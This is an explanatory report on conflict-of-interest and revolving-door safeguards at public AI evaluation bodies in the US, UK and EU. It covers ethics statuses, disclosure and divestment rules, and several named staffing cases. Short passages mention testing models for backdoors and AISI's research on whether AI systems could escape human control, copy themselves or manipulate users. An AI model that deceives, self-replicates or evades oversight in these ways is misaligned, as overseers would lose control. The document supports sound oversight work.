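# Conflict-of-interest and revolving-door safeguards for public AI evaluation bodies

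## What public AI evaluation bodies do and how their interests can conflict

A public AI evaluation body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI systems, whether or not it also has the power to regulate them. Its staff measure what a system can do, such as break into a computer network or help someone design a pathogen, and how well its safety features withstand attempts to bypass them. Much of this testing happens before the system is released to the public. Britain and the United States set up the first such bodies in 2023, and both recruited from AI developers, which had much of the expertise. A tester may therefore own shares in the developer whose system is being tested, hope to work there soon, or have friends on the team whose release date depends on the result.

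Governments already have rules for officials with private interests in their work. Most predate AI testing, and how well the rules fit it depends on what the testing bodies do and what they can demand.

### The American, British and European bodies

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The newest name follows an executive order that has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition for now, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

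Under the remit set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign systems for backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone can trigger later) and covert foreign influence. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released for anyone to download. CAISSI works with American developers through voluntary agreements and has no power to demand a model from them.

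The center is also small. The think tank IFP estimated its operating budget for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked Congress to raise the center's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), though NIST was still inviting comments on its draft guidance.

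Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISSI, it tests for misuse in cyberattacks and for weaknesses in safeguards, but it studies the behaviour of AI systems in more depth. Its researchers examine whether a system does what its makers intended, whether people could keep control of one that did not, and whether a system could copy itself or manipulate its users. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which is over five times CAISSI's budget at any recent exchange rate, although Britain is a much smaller country. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British share of total government spending. AISI is not a regulator either, and developers voluntarily give it access to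 unreleased models.

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that neither of the others has. It is part of the European Commission, which has said the Office employs more than 125 people, including engineers, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Its powers come from the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) and apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 91 the Commission can require documents from a developer. Under Article 92 the Office can evaluate a model, through a programming interface or the source code, if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the Union. Article 93 lets the Commission call for fixes, or for the model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

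If a developer refused to hand over a model, CAISSI and AISI could complain or ask for new legislation, but they would not have the model. The Commission, under Article 101, has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act sets aside no period for government testing before release, so a body with no powers may see a new model sooner than the regulator does.

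Whether an evaluation body has regulatory powers affects its conflicts of interest as well as safety. A tester without such powers has to stay on reasonable terms with developers to keep testing. A regulator can risk annoying them, but because its decisions are binding, a developer has more to gain from a sympathetic official there.

### How a model reaches the testers

Pre-deployment access means a tester can use a system before its public release. In the United States, a developer can give this access through two routes run by different agencies.

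The older route is an agreement with CAISSI. On 5 May 2026 the center, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, and a spokesperson said those partnerships continued under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government had renegotiated the earlier terms to match the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, its 2025 strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

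A test under one of these agreements starts when the developer offers a model. The developer often supplies a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. Testers want this version because they learn little about whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to do so. They therefore handle a more dangerous model than customers will get. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

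Testing an AI model takes judgement. A model's score depends heavily on the software and tools around it, so evaluators try different set-ups to find the most it can do. IFP describes them combing through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. An evaluator could therefore favour or harm a developer without falsifying anything. For example, stopping the search for a better set-up a few days early would make the model appear less dangerous, and few outsiders could tell.

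The results then go to the developer, which may fix the weaknesses they reveal but is not obliged to. Government experts share feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the center convenes. The results may never reach the public. In Britain, AISI shares what it learns with policymakers at home and in allied governments, and uses it to support the developers' own safety decisions. It describes its view of how the companies develop their models as "privileged access".

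The second American route comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure, so the public release may be later. The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. NIST has only a consulting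 role, and the order does not mention its testing center.

The resulting framework is not public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would get the details. That autumn, the government declined to produce key documents that the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. What outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. According to those sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files. The models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and officials from several offices would share the review. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) cited sources who said it was still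 unclear by September who would review the models or how a developer should approach the government.

Developers may not learn much either. Under the order, they receive assessments "as appropriate", with no deadline for an answer. The law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) concluded that a participating company would have little means to challenge a decision that its model is covered. The order calls for protections on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure, but outsiders cannot check what these require of reviewers while the framework remains secret.

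### Why this work is unusually exposed

A drug company must satisfy the regulator before it can sell a new drug, but an AI developer in Britain or the United States does not have to satisfy the public testing body before releasing a model. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the accord of 29 September 2026, a set of safety commitments signed by six American companies, is also voluntary. A developer could in principle respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model from the testing body, and everyone who works there knows this. It is hard to say how strong this pressure is in practice. Developers also benefit from the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and a company that withdrew after a bad result would face questions about why.

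The skills are also scarce, and a few developers employ a large share of the people who have them. AISI's technology chief once led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. IFP points out that competition keeps much of the knowledge about the most advanced systems secret, so a government that hired nobody from industry would struggle to know what to look for. But public testers can usually expect a raise on leaving, quite possibly from a company whose models they have tested. IFP's cost model uses a federal salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary scale, and assumes that senior researchers would need to be paid more.

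Evaluation results can also affect developers' launch schedules and investors' money. If the NSA designates a model as covered, a participating developer may have to allow for a government review of up to a month in its launch plans. A finding that safeguards fail could delay the release longer. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Microsoft are publicly traded, so an evaluator who knows before anyone else that a flagship model has done badly or very well may hold information that investors would pay for. The effect on share prices is an inference and will vary by company, since one test of one model probably matters less to Microsoft than to a company that sells little besides AI.

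### Kinds of conflict

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could improperly influence an official duty, or could reasonably be seen to. An evaluator who left a developer last year and still holds shares in it has an actual conflict if her manager assigns her to test that developer's next model. While she is building a general tool for reading test transcripts, the conflict is only potential, but it would become actual if she were reassigned to test that model. If she has sold all her shares and feels no loyalty to the firm, she still has an apparent conflict when her name appears on a favourable report about it, because readers cannot know that she has no remaining interest and may reasonably doubt the report. An apparent conflict can do real damage, because an evaluation that people do not believe is of little use even when it is right.

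These are all personal conflicts. An institutional conflict is between two duties or dependencies of the body itself, whatever its staff own. CAISSI's mandate contains one: it tests American systems for dangers to national security, but it is also the industry's main point of contact in government, with instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation and help secure American dominance in technical standards. Gates and Szakal justify its larger budget partly by the country's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Reporting an alarming finding about an American model would fulfil CAISSI's testing duty but undermine its promotional one. AISI's conflict is milder. It helps companies improve their safeguards and also tests safeguards, so it may end up assessing work it advised on. The AI Office both promotes AI in Europe and enforces the Act. Pressure can also come from elsewhere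 in government, including defence partners with their own uses for a dangerous capability and the White House, to which CAISSI staff now informally report, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A double mandate gives people a reason to soften results, though it does not prove that anyone has done so.

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a public body and the industry it oversees. AISI's hiring of a former OpenAI team leader is an inbound case. The worry is that such a person brings shares, friendships and perhaps the old employer's way of seeing problems. An outbound case would be an evaluator who spends a year finding ways round one developer's safeguards and then joins its main rival. The evaluator may take secrets to the rival, or the hope of a job may have biased the work long before anyone made an offer. These two risks need different remedies.

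### The four main safeguards

Disclosure means that officials report their shareholdings, outside work and relevant relationships to someone who can judge whether these create a conflict. It is meant to prevent hidden interests, and the other safeguards depend on it because nobody can act on a conflict they do not know about. Disclosure alone does not change incentives, since an evaluator who has declared her shares still gains when they rise.

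Divestment, which means selling or otherwise giving up a financial interest, is meant to stop officials from profiting from their own findings. It does not remove conflicts that arise from friendships or career hopes.

People with interests they cannot sell, or have not yet sold, can recuse themselves from a matter, which is meant to keep them from influencing the result. How much this disrupts the work depends on how many others can do the job. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so CAISI's $15 million would pay for roughly 43 people even if it spent nothing on computing. A group that size may have only a handful of specialists in one kind of test, and if several of them came from the same developer, recusal could leave too few to test that developer's models properly.

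Post-employment limits restrict the jobs former officials may take, or the contact they may have with their old office, often for a cooling-off period of a year or more. They are meant to make officials less tempted to please a future employer, and to stop them from selling their access and inside knowledge. Strict limits also make the public job less attractive to the specialists these bodies find hard to recruit.

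All four safeguards apply to individuals. Even if an evaluation body's staff owned no shares and never left, the body would still depend on the developer it was evaluating for access to the next model. Reducing that dependence requires different measures, such as secure funding, fixed publication rules or a legal right of access.

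## Establish which ethics rules bind each person

How far each of these safeguards applies to a person depends on their legal status, which can differ between people who do the same work at an evaluation body. Suppose two researchers at NIST run the same test on the same model, and both own shares in its developer. One is a federal employee and may be committing a crime, because section 208 of the US criminal code bars employees from official matters in which they have a financial interest. The other is a guest researcher, whom NIST hosts but does not employ. Section 208 does not cover him, and he may never have had to disclose the shares. Anyone running or auditing such a body therefore has to start by listing everyone who can see models or results and classifying each person from their appointment papers, because job titles are a poor guide to legal status.

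### American staff who are employed, part-time, lent or visiting

A regular employee draws a federal salary and is subject to all the rules. She may have to report her finances, must stay out of matters that affect her own interests or those of an outside employer, and faces limits on lobbying her former colleagues after she leaves. Section 209 also bans anyone else from paying her for her government work, and both she and the payer can go to prison for breaking it.

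A regular employee may still be formally employed by her old company. The administration's U.S. Tech Force, for example, recruits technologists for a year or two, some of them on unpaid leave from their companies. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) advises that these recruits may keep their restricted stock units, which are shares that a company has promised and hands over in instalments while the person stays employed, because the stock rewards past work. The advice comes with conditions. For example, the company should make any discretionary award before it nominates the employee, and should not give people on government leave better benefits than people on comparable leave. The Office of Personnel Management had asked the department's lawyers to assume that recruits would step aside from anything affecting their company, which leaves open whether they can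 do so in practice. The partner companies include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

 

The same reasoning could apply outside the Tech Force, so the American testing center could in principle recruit a developer's employee on these terms, but they are poorly suited to an evaluation body. The lawyers' example was a fairly inexperienced employee of a large, diversified company, working on a discrete technology project at an agency where the company was one contractor among others. They treated a substantial pattern of dealings between agency and company as a warning sign, and they set aside start-ups because their stock practices vary. The center is small and deals with a handful of developers over the products that determine what their stock is worth. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W.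 Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" there. Fortune (2026) reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, has promised guardrails such as keeping recruits out of procurement decisions, but that restriction would do little at a body whose main product is test results.

A special government employee is someone, paid or unpaid, whom an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. That averages two and a half days a week, which leaves time for a second job, even at a developer. Section 208 still applies and treats the second employer's interests as the employee's own, but the ban on outside pay does not apply, and the limits after leaving are narrower. An auditor should compare the days worked with the agency's original estimate, because someone who now works nearly full time may still be under the lighter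 rules.

Agencies can also borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. OPM lists the eligible lenders as state and local governments, universities, tribal governments and certain other organisations, including some nonprofits. Commercial companies are not eligible, so a developer cannot lend its staff this way. The home employer often keeps paying the salary, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of it. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *5 USC 3374*, treats a borrowed person as an agency employee for the main ethics laws. A borrowed professor must therefore stay out of matters that affect her university's finances as well as her own. The law does not treat the interests of the university's donors as hers.

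Guest researchers are the least regulated. NIST hosts about 2,800 associates and facility users, including guest researchers, contractors and company researchers on joint projects, according to its *0693-0067 NAIS Supporting Statement 2024* (2024). Under NIST's *Domestic Guest Researcher Agreement* (2010), most American guests give up any claim to federal pay and agree to follow the agency's administrative rules. The agreement contains no duty to report shareholdings, no recusal rule and no limit on later jobs.

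It does contain one useful restriction, which bars guests from projects that may involve another organisation's trade secrets unless NIST makes an explicit exception. An unreleased AI model contains many trade secrets, so this default should keep guests out of pre-deployment testing, and an auditor should ask to see every exception.

NIST also used to ask American guests for less information than foreign ones. GAO's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a review by Congress's audit agency, found that Americans had to disclose only their employment and affiliations, while foreign guests also had to report other positions, research funding and any part in foreign talent recruitment programmes. NIST planned to adopt a fuller form for Americans from September 2024. But even the longer list targets foreign influence, and a guest could complete it without disclosing a large holding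 in an AI developer.

### Rob Reich's loan from Stanford

In April 2024 the political philosopher Rob Reich joined the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of today's American center, as a senior adviser. His role included bringing in the views of civil society groups. The Commerce Department described him as being on "public service leave" from Stanford University in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He worked at the institute full time until 17 January 2025.

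Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalled that Stanford had loaned him to the government and that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost it nothing. Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, which ran on what he called "couch change" from the Commerce budget. He used his sabbatical for the work, and a university programme called Scholars in Service also made the leave possible "in part", according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024). That programme covered gaps in salary, usually up to two quarters of full-time pay (Haas Center for Public Service, *Scholars in Service Program*).

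Stanford announced a nine-month placement for Reich. Full-time, that is around 190 working days, which exceeds the 130-day limit for a special government employee. Reich described a law under which outside organisations can pay for people to become full-time federal employees. This fits the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, though he did not name it. If he served under that Act, section 208 covered him, and he had to stay out of matters affecting Stanford's finances.

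Outsiders have to work out which ethics rules bound Reich, because the Commerce announcement gave neither the legal basis of his appointment nor the source of his pay. The omission probably mattered little in his case, since he was on loan from a university and did not run tests. It would matter more for someone who scores models, and one extra line in each announcement would fix it.

### The dispute over outside funders

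The second case is the Biden White House, which borrowed staff under the same law, though it was not an evaluation body. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the arrangement using documents obtained under freedom-of-information law. Jason Matheny, founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House roles from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, on loan from Georgetown to help with AI policy.

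The link to a developer is through CSET's funding, almost all of which came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep them.

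In a July 2024 letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz argued that large AI companies were shaping federal policy through government staff whose salaries were paid by outside groups. He complained that agencies do not have to report these staff loans to OPM, which makes them hard for Congress to see, and asked for a list of everyone working at Commerce under such an arrangement. He also named Paul Christiano, the US institute's head of AI safety, as a former OpenAI team leader. Past employment at a developer is a separate concern, because it raises questions even when the government pays the whole salary.

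Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. The Justice Department opinion on stock offers a broader defence, quoting President Kennedy's 1961 warning that excessive ethics rules could keep qualified people out of government. The department had earlier accepted Stanford's explanation that it grants leave for public service to let faculty serve the public good, not to pay them for government work.

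The documents weaken part of the charge against Buchanan. Georgetown paid his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the foundation was not paying for his White House work. Anthropic's later support for the export limits also does not show that it or Moskovitz had influenced them, since a person worried about China could favour the limits for independent reasons. In Reich's case, outside money did pay for his government work, but it came from a university, and the account of his appointment describes no comparable chain of connections to a developer.

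The critics have a stronger case about what the rules overlook. Section 208 would have barred Buchanan from matters affecting Georgetown's finances, but not from matters affecting only Georgetown's donor or a developer in which the donor had invested. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Without a change in the law, an evaluation body could ask each lending institution to disclose its largest funders and their stakes in developers before accepting anyone from it.

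Cynthia Brown of the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington told Nextgov/FCW, in a comment about the Tech Force, that people who want to do government work should leave their companies first. This seems reasonable for a post that involves judging a former employer's models. If the rule covered everyone on loan from a university, a small evaluation body would lose some of its cheapest expertise for a smaller gain in independence.

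### Britain and the European Union

AISI belongs to a government department, so its employees are civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts. The Civil Service Code and the Civil Service Management Code require them to be impartial and to declare relevant interests, and the Business Appointment Rules can restrict their next job.

Ministers can also appoint a chair or adviser from outside. The Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies requires appointees to register their interests and withdraw from discussions in which they have a stake. It is written for the boards of public bodies, but AISI is part of a department and has no statutory board of its own, so an auditor should check whether the letter of appointment applies the Code.

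Secondees remain employees of another organisation, which in Britain can be a company. Their duties at AISI depend heavily on the secondment agreement. The Business Appointment Rules apply to them, but generally not when they return to the employer that lent them. If that employer is a developer, this is the move that matters most. Consultants are bound by their contracts, and the civil service rules apply to them only where the contract says so.

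The European Commission's staff rules are more uniform. Under the EU Staff Regulations, officials may not take outside instructions, must report any personal interest that could impair their independence, and must notify the Commission of any new job they take within two years of leaving. The Conditions of Employment of Other Servants extend these duties, with some adjustments, to temporary and contract agents. This matters at the AI Office because it has recruited technology specialists as contract agents, and many of them can expect to return to industry.

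A separate Commission decision governs seconded national experts. Their home employer, normally a public authority, keeps paying their salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. During the posting they must serve only the Commission's interests, but they usually return to their home employer, which may be a ministry promoting a national AI developer.

| Status | Who pays | Disclosure and recusal | After leaving | Main gap |
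|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regular employee | Agency | Financial report in many posts; section 208 | Full federal limits | May be on leave from a developer and keep its stock |
| US special government employee | Agency or nobody; an outside employer may also pay | Usually a financial report; section 208 | Narrower limits | Can work for a developer at the same time |
| US lent employee | Home employer, agency or both | Broadly as for an employee | Broadly as for an employee | The home employer's donors |
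| NIST guest researcher | Usually home employer or sponsor | Affiliations; no section 208 duty | Trade-secret law, but no job limits | Shareholdings can stay hidden |
| UK civil servant | Department | Civil service codes | Business Appointment Rules | Much depends on the department's judgement |
| UK public appointee | Department, or unpaid | Board members' Code, if it applies | Terms of appointment | The Code may not apply automatically |
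| UK secondee | Home employer, often with reimbursement | Secondment agreement | Business Appointment Rules, with an exception for returning home | Return to an interested lender |
| UK consultant | Department, directly or through a firm | Contract | Contract | No automatic civil service duties |
| EU official | Commission | Staff Regulations | Two years of notifying new jobs | The Commission decides case by case |
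| EU temporary or contract agent | Commission | Similar to an official | Similar, with adjustments | Short contracts and frequent moves to industry |
| EU seconded national expert | Home employer, plus a Commission allowance | Separate Commission decision | General duty of integrity and discretion | Continuing tie to the home employer |

### Bodies hosted by institutes and universities

Some governments have placed their evaluation bodies outside the civil service. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public corporation whose employees are not national civil servants. Officials on loan from ministries may work beside them under different rules. For an auditor, the agency's staff regulations are therefore as important as Japan's public service ethics law.

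South Korea put its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. Korean anti-corruption and conflict-of-interest laws cover many public organisations besides ministries, so the laboratory's researchers may have statutory duties without being civil servants. This depends on the laboratory's legal designation, which the government can change.

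Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Researchers there are university employees, and the university's conflict-of-interest policy and the government's funding agreement cover much of what a civil service code would cover elsewhere. University policies commonly allow consulting and company-funded research, subject to disclosure or approval. Unless the funding agreement forbids it, a professor could therefore take research money from a developer whose model she is testing without breaking any rule of her employment.

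## Disclose and dispose of financial interests before work begins

Once an evaluation body knows which rules bind a recruit, it has to find out what she owns. It should ask between the job offer and the first day, before she has seen any unreleased models and while she can still turn the job down. An engineer leaving an AI developer may have most of her wealth in its shares, and she may find that the government job will cost her several years' salary.

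### What recruits declare, and who sees it

American officials use two forms from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees ethics programmes across the executive branch. Senior officials file Form 278e within 30 days of starting. They list assets worth more than $1,000 in bands of value, along with debts, outside positions and arrangements with former employers. They must later report most share trades within 45 days. Their agency's ethics staff review the form, and anyone may request a copy.

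More junior staff file the confidential Form 450 if their duties could create a conflict. The Office of Government Ethics' *Use OGE Confidential Financial Disclosure Resources this Filing Season* (2026) lists the form's five parts as assets and income, liabilities, outside positions, agreements, and gifts and travel. Filers name each asset but not its value, so an ethics official has to ask whether a stock holding is worth $20,000 or $2 million. Most people who run tests probably belong in this group, but some may file nothing because agencies decide post by post who must file. CAISSI could close that gap by requiring a form from every employee who sees unreleased models or results.

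The administration is also moving some career posts into Schedule Policy/Career, a new category with weaker job protection. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements* (2026), each post keeps the filing status it had before the move.

The public form can badly understate the value of a private holding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a filer may value an asset at its purchase price, if she gives the date, and may value private stock at the company's year-end book value. An early employee who paid $40,000 for shares now worth $2 million could therefore report them in the $15,001 to $50,000 band. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) is collecting ideas for improving both forms before their next renewal, due in August 2027 (*OGE News Feed*, 2026). One useful change would be to require filers to report the latest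 price investors paid for a private company's shares.

In Britain, civil servants at AISI must tell the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) if their work could affect the value of any shares that they or their close family hold. DSIT can then tell them to sell the shares. It does not publish these declarations for ordinary staff. Its public registers cover board and committee members and people whom ministers appoint directly (DSIT, 2024).

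Even the published registers vary in what they disclose. DSIT names more than 20 private companies in one person's entry. ARIA, a government research funding agency, collects personal shareholdings but leaves them out of its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026). ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, is also vice-chair of AISI's external advisory board. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that DSIT had omitted AI interests held through his company, Entrepreneur First, from his public register. The department replied that he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full" and was selling those that overlapped with his duties. If so, the department could manage the conflict, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

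A candidate for a European Commission post must report any actual or potential conflict of interest on a form before the Commission recruits her. Article 11a of the EU Staff Regulations then forbids her to keep or acquire an interest in a company that is under the Commission's authority or deals with it, if the interest is large enough to impair her independence. For AI Office staff, these companies include every developer of general-purpose models sold in Europe. The article sets no monetary threshold, so the Commission must judge each holding individually. It does not publish the declarations of ordinary staff.

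### The American criminal rule and its exemptions

A federal employee violates section 208 if she participates personally and substantially in a particular matter that she knows would directly and predictably affect her financial interests. A particular matter is one focused on specific people or firms, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. The law treats the interests of her spouse and minor children as her own, so an evaluator who owns no stock in a developer still has a conflict if her husband does. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if she acted wilfully. An employee can comply by selling the conflicting interest or recusing herself from the matter.

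The Office of Government Ethics' test is whether a matter affects the company's own finances, so a matter can create a conflict of interest even if it would never move the share price. Suppose an evaluator owns Alphabet shares and her team is testing an Anthropic model. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google owns about 14% of Anthropic. The team's findings might have far too little effect to show in Alphabet's share price, but they could still affect the value of Google's stake.

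OGE has exempted some small holdings, up to dollar limits that depend on the kind of matter. The examples in the table assume that a test of one developer's model is a matter to which that developer is a party.

| Holding | Limit for the employee, spouse and minor children together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded shares in a party to the matter | $15,000 across all parties | Microsoft shares, during a test of a Microsoft model |
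| Publicly traded shares in an affected company that is not a party | $25,000 across all affected companies, parties included | Alphabet shares, during a test of an Anthropic model |
| Publicly traded shares, in a matter of general application | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all | Shares in several developers, during work on guidance for the whole industry |
| Sector funds, which concentrate on one industry | $50,000 across affected funds in the sector | A technology fund |
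| Diversified mutual funds | None | A fund that tracks the whole stock market |

A rule in the Federal Register (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000, but inflation has since cut the real value of that $15,000 by more than 40%. The sector-fund exemption came from the same revision, and *Proposed Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* explains that a family has to add together its holdings in all affected funds in the sector. Many investors now own funds marketed as AI funds, which may look diversified but not meet the legal definition. The Office of Government Ethics issued guidance in 2024 on when such "thematic" funds count as sector funds, and an ethics official should check each one before a recruit relies on the unlimited exemption.

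### Why developer equity is hard to deal with

OGE wrote the exemptions for ordinary investors with brokerage accounts. They cover small holdings of publicly traded securities, so $500 of private stock in a developer can disqualify an evaluator even though $15,000 of Microsoft stock would not. Holding the private stock through a venture fund does not exempt it either, because the mutual-fund exemption applies only to funds registered under the Investment Company Act of 1940, and private venture funds are not.

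Options, which give their holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, also fit the small-holdings exemption poorly. The definition of "security" in the Code of Federal Regulations includes common and preferred stock, bonds and limited partnership interests, but not options. An evaluator who holds options worth a few thousand dollars in a listed developer therefore cannot safely rely on the exemption.

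Selling shares in a private company is often slow. The company may have to approve the buyer or may have the right to buy the shares first, and employees may have to wait for a sale that the company organises. A developer can therefore influence when a future evaluator of its models can sell her shares and at what price. The body should settle the terms of sale before she starts, so that she never has to ask a favour of a company whose models she is testing.

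An employee cannot sell unvested options because she has not yet earned the right to use them. They usually lapse when she resigns, which removes the conflict but costs her whatever they were worth. If she takes leave instead, they may keep vesting. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in its Tech Force opinion, treats options that vest purely with time like restricted stock units. Under that reading, the vesting does not count as the company paying her for government work, but section 208 still applies to the options.

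A company could also speed up vesting so that the recruit can sell everything before she starts. The Office of Legal Counsel once approved this arrangement for a federal employee, partly because the company had made similar agreements with people who had to satisfy accounting rules or divide property in a divorce. It has declined to approve stock options or separation payments that former employers granted at their own discretion. If a developer makes a special exception for someone about to test its models, an ethics official should treat the exception as a large favour to her.

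Tax is another obstacle, since a sale may make many years of growth taxable in a single year. A certificate of divestiture lets a federal employee postpone the capital gains tax when she has to sell to comply with an ethics rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture*, she must get the certificate from OGE before selling and put the proceeds into US government securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days. She pays the postponed tax when she sells the new investments. In August 2025 OGE issued advice on certificates for assets that are hard to sell, which covers private sales and sales paid for in instalments.

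Special government employees and guest researchers cannot get a certificate of divestiture. A recruit who puts developer stock into a blind trust still knows the stock is there, and section 208 continues to apply until the trustee has sold it.

### What changes when a developer goes public

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its employees could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina. Lock-up agreements prevent many early holders from selling the rest until later (XTB, 2026). Someone with $2 million of stock on the employee terms could have sold about $200,000 worth at once, but would have had to keep the other $1.8 million or so, and with it most of the conflict of interest.

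A listing gives the shares a public price, which makes honest disclosure easier. It also brings them under the small-holdings exemptions, though a holding in a volatile stock can exceed the limit overnight. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, and fell back to about $95 by the afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An evaluator holding $14,000 of stock at the offer price would have been above the $15,000 limit as soon as trading opened. A body that lets staff keep small holdings should therefore set its own limit well below the legal one, or check the value of those holdings before each test.

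Shares also become much easier to buy once a company is listed. An evaluator who owned none when she filled in her form can later buy shares and create a conflict, so one declaration at entry is no longer enough. Listing also makes it easier to trade on confidential test results, which is a separate offence from taking part in a matter despite a conflict of interest.

### Ian Hogarth's arrangement at AISI

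The technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI, in June 2023. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* reports that he had invested in more than 40 start-ups. On his appointment, he and DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, agreed on how to manage his interests. The terms appear in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025).

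They identified four of Hogarth's investments as directly within the taskforce's scope: the developers Anthropic and Stability AI, the AI safety company Conjecture, and Lakera, which sells security for AI systems. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that the department had judged out of scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI but "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from them.

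He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of their worth at the time of sale. Private sales are slow, and the fixed price kept him from gaining on the shares if Anthropic's value rose in the meantime, including through his own decisions.

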